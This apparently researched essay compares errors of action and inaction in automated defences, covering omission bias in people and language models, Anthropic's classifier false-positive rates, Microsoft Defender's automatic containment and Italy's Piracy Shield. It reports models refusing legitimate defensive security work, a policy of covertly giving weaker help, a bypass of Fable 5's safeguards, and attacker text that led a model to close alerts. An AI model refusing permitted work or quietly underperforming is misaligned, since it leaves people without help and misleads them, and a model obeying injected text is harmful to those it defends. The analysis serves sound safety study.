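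The doctrine does not always favour leaving things alone. Quinn imagines a train passenger on the way to save drowning people who sees somebody tied to the track. The passenger could stop the train but lets it run on to reach the drowning people. Quinn regards this as killing, because the passenger is using the train's motion for their own purpose. On that view, a company does harm if it sees its automated defence disabling a stranger's server and lets it continue for the sake of the protection. The same may be true of a company that knows an intruder is attacking strangers from its web server but keeps the server online for the sales.

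When an email filter blocks a genuine invoice, it interrupts a delivery that would otherwise have happened, so the loss is harm done. But suppose the company changes a setting so that every message waits until the filter releases it. Holding the invoice is now inaction, and releasing a malicious message is an act, although the recipient gets the same mail. It would be odd if a software setting could change which mistake was worse. A rights-based version of the doctrine avoids this by asking what each person is entitled to, and people may refuse mail at their own mailbox whichever way the filter works.

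### Omission bias in people

Psychologists call the tendency to prefer harmful inaction to less harmful action *omission bias*. Ritov and Baron asked 20 people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but can have fatal side effects. The subjects gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who wanted only to reduce the risk of death would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. The average answer was about 5.5, and it was similar when subjects were asked about supporting a law requiring vaccination.

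In another version, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so some vaccinated children still died of flu. The average rose to 7.1. Subjects were thus more tolerant of deaths from the vaccine's failure than of deaths from its side effects, even at the same death rate.

These answers give a crude estimate of w: accepting at most 5.5 deaths to prevent 10 implies a weight of about 1.8. But people were also reluctant when the vaccine merely failed, so a dislike of causing death can explain only part of this. Comparing 7.1 with 5.5 gives a weight of about 1.3. The sample was small and the choice hypothetical. Ritov and Baron also say most subjects showed no bias, so the averages partly reflect a substantial minority with strong views.

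Missing information made people even more reluctant. When subjects learned that only 100 in 10,000 children were susceptible to the side effects, and that no test could identify those children, the average fell from 5.5 to 4.4, although the overall risk was unchanged. A security team might react the same way when told that a few unidentified servers would not survive a restart, even if its estimate of H already included them.

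Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions*, reproduced a classic 1991 demonstration of omission bias in a preregistered experiment with 313 people. The vaccination studies are more contested. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question both whether these studies involve a true omission and whether they involve a bias. Ritov and Baron themselves note that the bias can reverse when the decision-maker is in a position of responsibility, as most people who run a company's defences are.

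### Omission bias in language models

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) put 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four language models: Llama 3.1-Instruct, Claude 3.5 and two from OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. Thirteen dilemmas set costs and benefits against moral rules, and the models usually endorsed inaction in these, more strongly than people did. The other nine set self-interest against the common good. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time in questions about helping others, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

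The models had a second bias, towards answering "no". Rewording a question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7. Both biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them strongly, while the version without that training did not.

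*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and a friend can kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will do so only if the driver says to, and in the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A model that declines to intervene in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second, so it must be favouring inaction itself. A model that intervenes in both has the opposite bias.

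| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

The bias towards inaction is therefore not universal, and GPT-4o, one of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested, is slightly biased towards action here. The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers selected scenarios likely to expose the bias. On a random sample from the full pool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose inaction in both versions only 8% of the time. None of the 13 models is among the strongest of late 2026.

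Asking the eight models in the main test to reason step by step cut their average rate of double inaction from 30% to 14%, but raised double action from 6% to 14%. Asking them for a tentative answer and then the best case against it increased double inaction to 40%. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers.

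Moral dilemmas don't show how often a model would wrongly leave an attack alone, because they state the consequences of each choice, whereas a defender has to estimate the probability of an attack. A model that leaves a compromised server connected may be giving extra weight to the harm of an outage, or may not have recognised the attack. The security tests don't show a general preference for inaction either. Gemini 4 closed many alerts about real attacks in Canale's simulation, but GPT-5.2 made wrong containments in most of its OpenSec episodes.

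Models also don't always act on their stated judgements. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports that GPT-5, working as an agent, consistently condemned morally questionable acts but frequently helped with them when asked. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), two open models acted against their moral judgements. Asking them to consider the stakes before acting brought their actions closer to those judgements.

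If a model favours inaction, the resulting error depends on the default that engineers have set. The bias leads to missed attacks if a server stays connected until the model isolates it, and to lost mail if suspicious emails stay in quarantine until the model releases them. Refusing to answer has the same effect as choosing the default, and *CORDA* (2026), a test of moral reasoning, scores refusals that way. The effect of a bias towards answering "no" depends instead on how the question is worded. The server stays online if the model is asked whether to isolate it, and goes offline if the model is asked whether to leave it connected. An organisation can look for both biases by giving the model the same incident with each default and each wording, and checking whether the outcome for the server changes.

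## How often do filters block the wrong thing?

A filter can have a low action threshold because a wrongful block usually does little harm. AI companies place such filters around their models to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has published figures on how often several of its filters intervene, ranging from 0.036% to 44%. The filters differ that much in strictness, but the percentages also have different denominators.

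### How an AI filter works

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built two filters for Claude. They listed permitted kinds of content, such as school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and had a language model produce many examples of each. They then trained one model to score users' requests and another to score Claude's answers. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second model estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If this score passes a cut-off, the answer stops.

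Moving a filter's cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of cut-offs and kept the one that caught the most attacks within set limits on wrongful refusals. One limit allowed these refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations. A filter's false-positive rate is therefore partly a design choice, and it means little without the share of attacks the filter catches at the same setting.

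A filter that scores every token has many chances to make a mistake. A 500-token answer gets 500 scores, and one stray high score is enough to stop it. If each score had an independent one in 100,000 chance of wrongly passing the cut-off, the filter would cut short about 0.5% of harmless answers of that length. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced this problem by averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens.

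Their system also works in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. The probe takes almost no extra computation, so it can screen every exchange. When it flags one, a separate classifier that needs more computation scores the request and answer together, and the system blocks the exchange only if a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores is high enough. On real traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, so about 99% of the probe's flags did not lead to a block. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time, but the user never notices it.

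### Why a wrongful block is usually a small error

When a filter blocks a harmless question, the person who asked it loses one answer. Their account and everything else they were using still work. They can usually see what happened, and they can ask again, try another model or complain.

Anthropic has reduced the loss further for its Fable models, the first of which, Fable 5, came out in June 2026 with unusually strict filters. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when the filter blocks a request, users learn of the block and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The harm of a wrongful block is then only the difference between the two models' answers, which can be trivial for a student but considerable for someone whose problem only the stronger model can solve.

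One of the filters on Fable 5 was at first invisible to users. The model's technical documentation set out a policy of giving less effective help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison describes an outcry over this policy. Anthropic apologised and made the interventions visible. A hidden block is worse than an open one that is wrong just as often, because the user may rely on the poorer answer and has no reason to try again.

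A block may also go unnoticed when no person is using the model directly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, developers whose software calls the model have to set up the substitute model themselves. If they haven't, one mistaken block could stop a long job overnight.

### What the published rates measure

Sharma and colleagues set their first filter very strictly and offered prizes for getting past it. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made the service close to useless. An improved version with a similar scope had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. Another filter, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. In automated tests, attacks on the model succeeded 86% of the time without this filter and less than 5% with it.

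The 0.38% is a share of all conversations, and it includes any correct refusals. Few people ask a chatbot for chemical weapons, so most of the 19 refusals were probably mistakes. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

Cunningham and colleagues ran their successor system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of all queries. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but that figure is a share of conversations, which can each contain many queries, and the two filters covered different subjects. Their comparison of four designs, all measured per query, is more informative.

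| Design | Queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 0.019 | 100 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 0.038% | 0.009 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 0.009 | 28 |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 0.050% | 0.005 | 3.5 |

On this measure, refusals fell by about a third rather than seven eighths. The final design refuses slightly more queries than the two before it, but it has fewer weaknesses and a much lower cost. The newer designs reduced both kinds of error compared with the previous generation, but choosing among them still meant accepting more of one kind to get less of the other.

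### The filters on the 2026 models

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A rate near 5% would be 100 times that of the earlier system, although a session can contain many queries. The rate is higher mainly because the new filters cover far more topics, including much of cybersecurity and, at launch, almost all of biology.

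Anthropic set the filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. Under what it calls a safety margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic justifies this low action threshold by the damage that one serious misuse could do.

The 5% figure is the share of all sessions in which the filters trigger, whether or not the block is justified. SecurityBrief UK quotes a practitioner who took it for a false-positive rate and reported seeing significantly more wrongful blocks in testing. The figure and the practitioner's report can both be correct. In an invented example, the filters trigger in 50 of 1,000 sessions, and ten of those 50 involve real misuse. The filters have then wrongly interrupted 40 of 990 harmless sessions, or 4%, and 80% of their interventions are mistakes. If only 100 of the 1,000 sessions touch on biology or security, the filters interrupt half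 of those. A security team that tests the model on its own work would see a rate close to that half.

Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology-related requests. If the new filter catches as many harmful requests as the old one, about 85% of the blocks at launch were unnecessary by the August standard, and the original filter's precision was at most 15%. Anthropic had expected many false positives but argued that the alternative was to delay the model for everybody by weeks or months.

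Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reports 85% fewer biology interventions, for Fable 5.1 in September. This is probably the same improvement, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes its biology safeguards as the same as Fable 5's. For cybersecurity, Axios reports roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users. The system card also describes a test on harmless traffic only, for which Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5, a less capable model with looser filters.

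Filters can also become stricter suddenly. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users until 1 July. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do, but it still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A company in this position has good reason to err on the side of blocking, because the missed attack led to a government order within days, whereas the extra false positives led to complaints from programmers.

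*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test of the model on harmless exam questions, warns that any false-positive rate describes the classifier only at the time of testing, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

### Whose idea of a wrongful block?

A false-positive rate also depends on what the filter's owner wants to block. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It wants to block the most dangerous, such as writing ransomware, and to allow clearly benign ones, such as fixing known flaws or analysing logs. A third group covers high-risk activities that are also ordinary professional work, such as testing a client's defences by breaking in with permission. Anthropic blocks these on purpose because the filter can't determine who has permission. Anthropic considers the fourth group, lower-risk activities,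 mostly acceptable, but the filter's safety margin still blocks a large fraction of them.

When a filter blocks a professional tester who has a signed contract, the block is therefore not counted as a false positive. For the tester it is an error of commission, since nobody was attacking anything. Anthropic runs verification programmes that supply the information the filter lacks and give approved security teams and life scientists looser filters.

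Models can also refuse requests themselves, without a separate filter, and two studies measured such refusals on legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias (2026)* tested defensive security tasks and found that models refused 43.8% of requests for help with making systems harder to attack, 34.3% of malware analysis requests and 18.9% of incident response requests, but no log analysis requests. The overall meaning of a request predicted refusal much better than alarming keywords did, and defensive work often resembles an attack in meaning. These refusals may do serious harm, because a responder who can't get malware analysed during an attack loses time while the damage continues.

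*BioFirewall (2026)* tested three Claude models on biological sequences, some of them toxins and the rest harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences. The difference on toxins could be chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is far too large to be, so Opus 4.8 gave similar protection with many fewer wrongful refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of the harmless sequences, but it also let every toxin through.

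Some detectors make more mistakes than would be acceptable in a filter, because they only pass cases to people for review. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Fable 5 assess each conversation after answering. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, about 93% of its flags would be wrong. That is tolerable in a review queue, but a filter with the same false-positive rate would interrupt 1% of all harmless conversations and annoy a great many people.

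### When a block covers a whole country

Italy's Piracy Shield is also a blocking system, but its mistakes can be large and hard to fix by retrying. Under a 2023 law, rights holders such as football leagues report the web domains and IP addresses (the numerical addresses of machines on the internet) of illegal streams, and internet providers must block them across the country within 30 minutes. The system is automated, but it is not AI. It acts on rights holders' reports, so its record shows what effects a wrongful block can have, but not how often an AI would order one.

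The deadline is short because a football match lasts about two hours, and a check that took a day would make the block useless. But the rights holder who makes the report bears almost none of the harm if the report is wrong or too broad.

In October 2024, Piracy Shield cut off Google Drive, a file-storage service, for users in Italy, after a report led to a block on a Google domain that the service uses for downloads. The people who lost access to their files for the evening had nothing to do with football streams. Retrying didn't help because every request to the domain was blocked, and many users would have been unable to tell the block from a fault at Google.

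*A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement (2025)* calls this kind of error overblocking, and calls missing an intended target underblocking. Overblocking is a particular risk with IP addresses, because many unrelated websites can share one. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade (2020)* examined addresses on five security block lists unrelated to Piracy Shield and found that almost half hosted only one domain. It concluded that good block lists do little collateral damage.

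That is reassuring about the typical address, but a few heavily shared ones can account for nearly all the harm. Suppose a regulator blocks 100 addresses, each of which hosts a pirate stream. Fifty host nothing else, 49 also host two lawful websites each, and one belongs to a large content delivery network and also hosts 10,000 lawful websites. Counted by address, the regulator's precision is 100%, yet the blocks cut off 10,098 lawful websites, 99% of them on that one address.

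Piracy Shield now makes so many blocks that rare cases will occur. Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026) counts more than 121,000 domain blocks and 20,000 actions on IP addresses since the law took effect. Glyn Moody, a critic of the system who writes for Techdirt, cites academic research from late 2025 that found economic, technical and operational harm. Italy had greatly extended the system's powers earlier that year, and Moody sees no sign that the government has responded to the criticism.

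Cloudflare, whose delivery network carries many unrelated websites on shared addresses, has fought the system in court. Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* reports that in July 2026 a court in Rome rejected Cloudflare's challenge and upheld a €14 million fine from the communications regulator. Cloudflare plans to appeal. It argues that private parties can block large amounts of lawful content with no government oversight, meaningful checks or right of appeal. Cloudflare is an interested party, but the Google Drive block shows that its concern about lawful content is justified.

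A standing block on an address counts as an active response, even though the providers' equipment only refuses traffic, as a filter does. Filters are mild because they judge one item at a time and the person affected is usually there to object. Without those limits, blocking can do more harm. A block on a shared address, applied far from both the website and its visitors, can take more services offline than isolating a company's server would, and the people who run those services may be the last to learn why.

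## How often does automated incident response hit the wrong target?

Microsoft publishes one of the few accuracy figures for software that disables accounts and cuts off machines on its own. Microsoft's documentation puts the confidence behind containment actions by automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft Defender, at 99% or higher. If that is right, at most about one containment in 100 hits something harmless. But Microsoft calculated this for its own product, and the figure doesn't cover the attacks the software misses or the harm each mistake does.

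### How Defender chooses its targets

Attack disruption has three stages. Defender first links related alerts from a company's computers, accounts, email and online applications into one incident. A login from an unusual country is weak evidence by itself, but much stronger if the same account starts copying files from a server a minute later. Defender then identifies the accounts and machines the attacker controls, and finally cuts them off.

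*Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes TITAN, a Microsoft system that scores files, internet addresses, email senders and similar items from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious). On average, 39% of the items start out unknown. TITAN links each item to the alerts in which it appeared, then repeatedly replaces each uncertain score with a weighted average of its neighbours' scores, while high-confidence scores stay fixed. An unknown address with equally strong links to two alerts scored 1 and one alert scored 0 would end up at about 0.67. A last step adjusts the scores so they work better as probabilities.

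The precision of these scores, averaged over harmless and malicious items, ranged from 82% to 99% in tests across 12 regions. In most regions the precision was too low for automatic containment, so Defender must need a stricter cut-off or further evidence before it acts. Freitas and Gharib report 99% precision for the disruptions themselves.

TITAN could also spread a mistake. An alert that has already led to an automatic disruption gets a fixed score of 1. If the disruption was wrong, the innocent files and addresses connected with it will look more suspicious, possibly at other companies too. TITAN limits this effect by deleting old items, keeping none for longer than a week. The design creates this risk, but there is no record of it causing an outage.

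Once Defender has chosen a target, it has four main ways of cutting it off.

| Action | How it works | What an innocent target loses |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Other machines that run Defender refuse to communicate with the device | Contact with those machines |
| Isolate device | Software on the device blocks nearly all of its network traffic | Almost everything online |
| Contain user | Machines that run Defender restrict sign-ins and remote file access by the account | Use of those machines |
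| Disable user | The company's central directory suspends the account | Everything that depends on the account |

Containing a user is milder than disabling the account, but it can work when disabling fails. An attacker who controls the central directory can re-enable a disabled account. Microsoft therefore sends the containment order to every protected machine, and each machine enforces it separately.

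Automatic isolation is the newest of the four. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that Microsoft introduced it as a preview, for employees' workstations only, and that it ends automatically after a set time. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) explains that on servers that everything else depends on, Defender restricts only the network functions the attacker is using, because full isolation could disrupt the business. This deals with cases like the lone DNS server in *SENTINEL-RL*.

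Microsoft points out that security staff can undo every automatic action, but doing so may take longer than expected. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a practitioner's analysis, warns that a laptop that sends all its traffic through a company VPN loses contact with Defender after isolation, so an order to release it may not arrive. If a laptop is offline when Defender decides to isolate it, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, so the owner could lose the connection on Thursday because of something that looked suspicious on Monday.

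### What the 99% figure measures

Microsoft defines confidence here as the precision of its detectors, the rules and models that recognise particular kinds of attack. It tries new detectors in audit mode before releasing them gradually. It decides which detections were right by combining its models' output, evidence from its other products and its experts' judgement. For the disruptions that TITAN supports, Freitas and Gharib also cite customer feedback and a manual review of thousands of incidents.

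The figure has one big advantage over a laboratory result. It comes from real companies, so it already reflects how rare attacks are.

The main weakness of Microsoft's precision figure is that Microsoft reviews Defender's actions itself, partly using the same evidence that led Defender to act. If an approved data migration looks exactly like ransomware in Defender's records, a reviewer who has only those records may wrongly conclude that Defender was right. Customers know about the migration, but the count is corrected only if they report the error, and they have less reason to report an isolation that ends by itself. If Microsoft hears about only half of the wrongful containments, a measured precision of 99% would mean a true precision of about 98%.

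Even a low error rate produces many errors at Microsoft's scale. In June 2025, Microsoft said it had disabled and contained 120,000 compromised user accounts in six months. At a precision of exactly 99%, 1,200 of those accounts, or about seven a day worldwide, would not have been compromised. This estimate is rough because the 99% applies to detections, and one detection can lead to several containments. Hundreds of thousands of organisations use the product, so most would not have had a wrongful containment in that time.

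In the same post, Microsoft said attack disruption starts only when Defender has "above 99.99% confidence in the presence of a cyberattack". This describes the software's confidence that an attack is under way, not how often it is right, so it doesn't mean that only 12 of the 120,000 accounts were innocent. The software can also correctly detect a break-in and still disable the wrong account. The 99% figure is more useful because Microsoft has explained what it means.

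Requiring 99% precision may be too strict for some targets and too lax for others. Suppose that wrongly isolating an office laptop does 5 units of harm, because an analyst soon releases it, and that isolating it in a real attack prevents 100. Defender should then isolate the laptop when the probability of a real attack is above 5/105, or about 5%. If an analyst could step in later and prevent 20 of those 100 units, the threshold for acting alone would rise only to about 6%. But if wrongly disabling the account that runs the company's order system does 20,000 units of harm, and disabling it in a real attack also prevents 100, the threshold is 99.5%.

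Microsoft has a practical reason to be strict, even with laptops, because a customer who turns the feature off after one bad outage loses all of its protection. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, say that full automation is often impractical because it needs around 99% confidence to avoid accidentally disabling critical systems. Their paper describes a different Microsoft system, which recommends actions but leaves the decision to analysts.

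### The attacks that Defender misses

Defender's precision could be 99% whether it stopped 100 or 900 of every 1,000 attacks. Freitas and Gharib report that TITAN increased the share of incidents Defender disrupts by 21% and made disruption 1.9 times as fast, but they do not give the share itself. A 21% increase could take it from 10% to about 12%, or from 70% to about 85%.

The paper on the recommendation system has more information on omissions. Its summary gives the recommended containment actions a precision of 99% and a recall of 62%. Recall normally means the share of real cases that a system catches, but here it means coverage, or how often the system has a recommendation to make, so the remaining 38% is not the share of attacks it misses.

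The 99% figure is also limited because the researchers trained and tested the model only on alerts for which analysts had contained an account, isolated a device or stopped a virtual machine. It shows that the model usually chooses the same action as the analyst, but not that the model can tell when to do nothing, which is the judgement that prevents errors of commission.

Another part of the system sorts incidents into real attacks, false alarms and activity that is genuine but harmless. In one region's test data, it put 220 of 1,149 real attacks (19%) into one of the two harmless groups. Freitas and Gharib call this kind of error rare, at 2.4%, but that is a share of all 9,160 incidents in the test. In normal use the system shows only its more confident verdicts, which cover 41% of incidents, so analysts would not see all of these mistakes. Still, 19% is the better guide to how often a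 model of this kind misses an attack when it must classify every incident.

An intrusion can also continue even when every containment is correct. In June 2025, an attacker broke into a web server at a public-sector organisation and within a day obtained credentials for the entire network. According to Microsoft, Defender blocked an administrator's account that the attacker was using, and the attacker moved on to others. Weeks later, the attacker returned, and Defender repeatedly blocked the accounts in use. The attacker still got into at least 14 servers by trying common passwords on many accounts, and the attack continued until 28 July. Defender may have made no errors of commission in those weeks, but it blocked each account only after the attacker had started using it.

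Microsoft responded by activating a feature called predictive shielding partway through the attack. When Defender detects signs of credential theft on a machine, the feature restricts the powerful accounts whose credentials were probably exposed there, before anyone misuses them. Here, it restricted a top-level administrator account that the attacker had not yet used. Microsoft credits the feature with wearing the attacker down, which is plausible, but other factors may have contributed.

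Acting this early makes it harder to define a wrongful containment. Suppose an intruder steals the credentials of 20 accounts and would have used two, but the system contains all 20. Every containment is correct if any account with stolen credentials is a proper target, but 18 are mistakes, and precision is 10%, if only the accounts the attacker would have used count. The first definition seems fairer because all 20 owners need new passwords anyway, though 18 of them would have lost access to their work unnecessarily. Microsoft's definition of the 99% doesn't specify how to count such cases.

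### What a fast response is worth

The main argument for accepting these errors is speed. In 2026, Microsoft published an account of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. An employee had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker. Two detection systems raised alerts, and Defender cut the computer off from the network 128 seconds later, having taken 102 of those seconds to decide to isolate it. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity.

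Those 128 seconds do not include the time before the alert. Microsoft's timeline places the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had a foothold for up to 53 minutes. But the response was far quicker than the typical response in Canale's simulation when a person reviewed every alert.

Microsoft chose this case to promote the feature, and one success can't show how often isolation is right. No one knows what the attacker would have done next, either. Microsoft writes only that waiting for a human to decide "could have been the difference" between a contained first step and stolen credentials.

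Another of Microsoft's examples comes closer to a comparison. In early 2024, attackers tried to encrypt about 2,100 user devices and 1,000 servers at a multinational organisation that ran Defender on the user devices and a competitor's product on the servers. Microsoft says that Defender saved more than 99% of the user devices in the second wave of the attack, and that the attackers encrypted every server. The example shows how large the benefit of a justified containment (B) can be, but it is not a fair test of the two products, because servers and laptops differ in many ways and Microsoft picked the example.

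Fast attacks strengthen the argument for acting without a review. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, estimates that AI attackers gain extra privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as human benchmarks. In December 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, called for quicker containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

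Some stages of an AI attack are slower, however. In an incident that SANS describes alongside its estimate, the attacking agent issued about 20,000 commands, but its full attack came four days after its first reconnaissance. A defensive system that detected the reconnaissance would have had plenty of time to ask a person before acting.

### When staff mistake the defence for the attack

A correct containment can also cause trouble. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a SANS research paper, studies how automated containment can disrupt the organisation it protects. One of its examples is a real incident from spring 2025, recounted in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). An employee entered a password on a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password change and restricted logins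 on several of the company's devices.

The company's security analysts saw the restrictions spreading and did not realise that Defender had imposed them. They thought an attacker was moving through the network and called in the security leadership for an emergency response. Only further investigation showed that Defender was responsible.

Defender had identified a real attack and the right account, so this would count as a success in any measurement of precision. The harm came from the analysts' confusion and was probably modest here, but a team that believes an attacker is everywhere may start shutting down healthy systems itself. Enriquez cites the incident as evidence that automated containment stops attacks quickly and that its effects are not always clear to the people in charge.

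Microsoft's documentation describes a yellow banner and an "Attack Disruption" label on affected incidents. These help an analyst who opens the incident in Defender, but someone who starts from a list of failed logins, or a call from a colleague who can't sign in, may not look there first.

### Provoking the defence

An attacker can also set off a defence on purpose, a tactic much older than AI. If a website locks an account after several wrong passwords, anyone who knows the account's name can lock out its owner. Enriquez tested whether something similar would work against attack disruption in a laboratory network with 18 user accounts. He imitated a hands-on intrusion through several accounts, which raised Defender's confidence enough to trigger containment. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator, which controlled the whole network, and nobody could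 use the network's central directory.

The accounts were behaving as if an attacker controlled them, so it would be misleading to call this a false positive. If a real attacker had controlled them, disabling any one of them could have been the right decision. The mistake was to disable all of them. CSO Online quotes Enriquez's explanation that such systems "do not consistently account for system-level impact" when they act.

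Suppose, with invented numbers, that disabling one account does 5 units of harm and prevents 100. Each of the 18 decisions looks sensible, and together they seem to do 90 units of harm. But if the last account belongs to the only person who could restore the others, disabling it stops the whole company, and the harm may be 5,000 units. A system that assesses each account separately doesn't account for this.

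Raising the threshold gives little protection against an intruder who wants the defence to react, because the intruder can keep adding evidence until it does. A threshold of 99% does keep out harmless events that resemble an attack, since few resemble one that closely. Canale's experiments showed the opposite manipulation, in which text from an attacker caused a model to close alerts. An AI defence may therefore have to withstand both kinds of manipulation.

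Enriquez's experiment shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would. The network was tiny, and a company with thousands of accounts and a well-protected emergency account would be harder to lock out completely. An intruder who controls several accounts can often do something more useful with them than get them disabled, so the method would mainly suit intruders who want to cause an outage or gain time. Johannes Ullrich, the dean of research at SANS, told CSO Online that if such tools aren't configured properly, attackers can use them to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay the response. He also considers automated response most important for organisations with too few security staff, which are presumably the least likely to have configured it carefully.

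Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should leave attack disruption on, because opting out "materially increases risk" and even a few more minutes can let an attacker do significant damage. It added that administrators can adjust the level of automation for groups of devices, exclude users, devices or addresses, and reverse any action at any time.

The first part of this reply is fairly persuasive, since a rare and somewhat awkward attack is a weak reason to give up protection against common ones. The promise of reversal is less reassuring in the case Enriquez studied, because someone has to sign in to reverse an action, and the local administrator account was among those disabled. A company can avoid this by exempting an emergency account in advance, but this leaves that account open to an attacker who finds it.

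### Independent tests and other vendors

Two outside tests of Microsoft Defender found no false positives. SecureIQLab's *MSFT XDR CyberRisk Validation Report* (2024) gave it 100% for resistance to false positives because it let harmless traffic and applications through and did not interrupt users' work. Defender also scored 100% for incident response and 81.25% for the accuracy of its investigations. Microsoft reports that Defender had no false positives in the 2024 evaluation by MITRE, a US research organisation that runs simulated attacks against security products.

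These results are good, but they can't confirm a precision of 99% in real use. Laboratory tests include a limited number of harmless events, and a product that wrongly flagged 0.3% of such events would still have about a one in 20 chance of making no errors on 1,000 of them. If one event in 1,000 were a real attack, that product's precision would be only about 25%. MITRE also tested detection, so its false positives were mistaken alerts that didn't cause anyone to lose an account or a network connection.

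Some other vendors also sell automatic containment, but figures from them are hard to find. Huntress' *Closing the Gap* describes a service that disables customers' compromised accounts, and acknowledges that this cuts users off from email, desktops and cloud applications. Huntress says this is intentional and lets customers exempt particular accounts. Huntress protects more than 2.5 million identities, so even a very low error rate could affect many people, but the announcement doesn't give one.

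Some newer products let an AI agent decide whether to contain a threat. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026), the security company Blackpoint launched one in July 2026 that contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself when its confidence is high. But according to WWT's *The Speed Problem*, a blog post by a technology reseller, most systems sold as "autonomous" investigate an alert and then leave the containment decision to a person. If so, there are still few real deployments in which to count an AI agent's wrongful containments, and most published error rates for such agents come from simulations.

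## What do tests of AI response agents show?

The designers of a simulation can count both kinds of error because they know which events are attacks. A company defending a live network rarely knows how many attacks it missed, and may never learn that a laptop it isolated was clean. Canale used a simulated corporate network to compare automatic containment with human review. The automatic version was faster but contained about half as many attacks as human review did.

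### Automatic containment against human review

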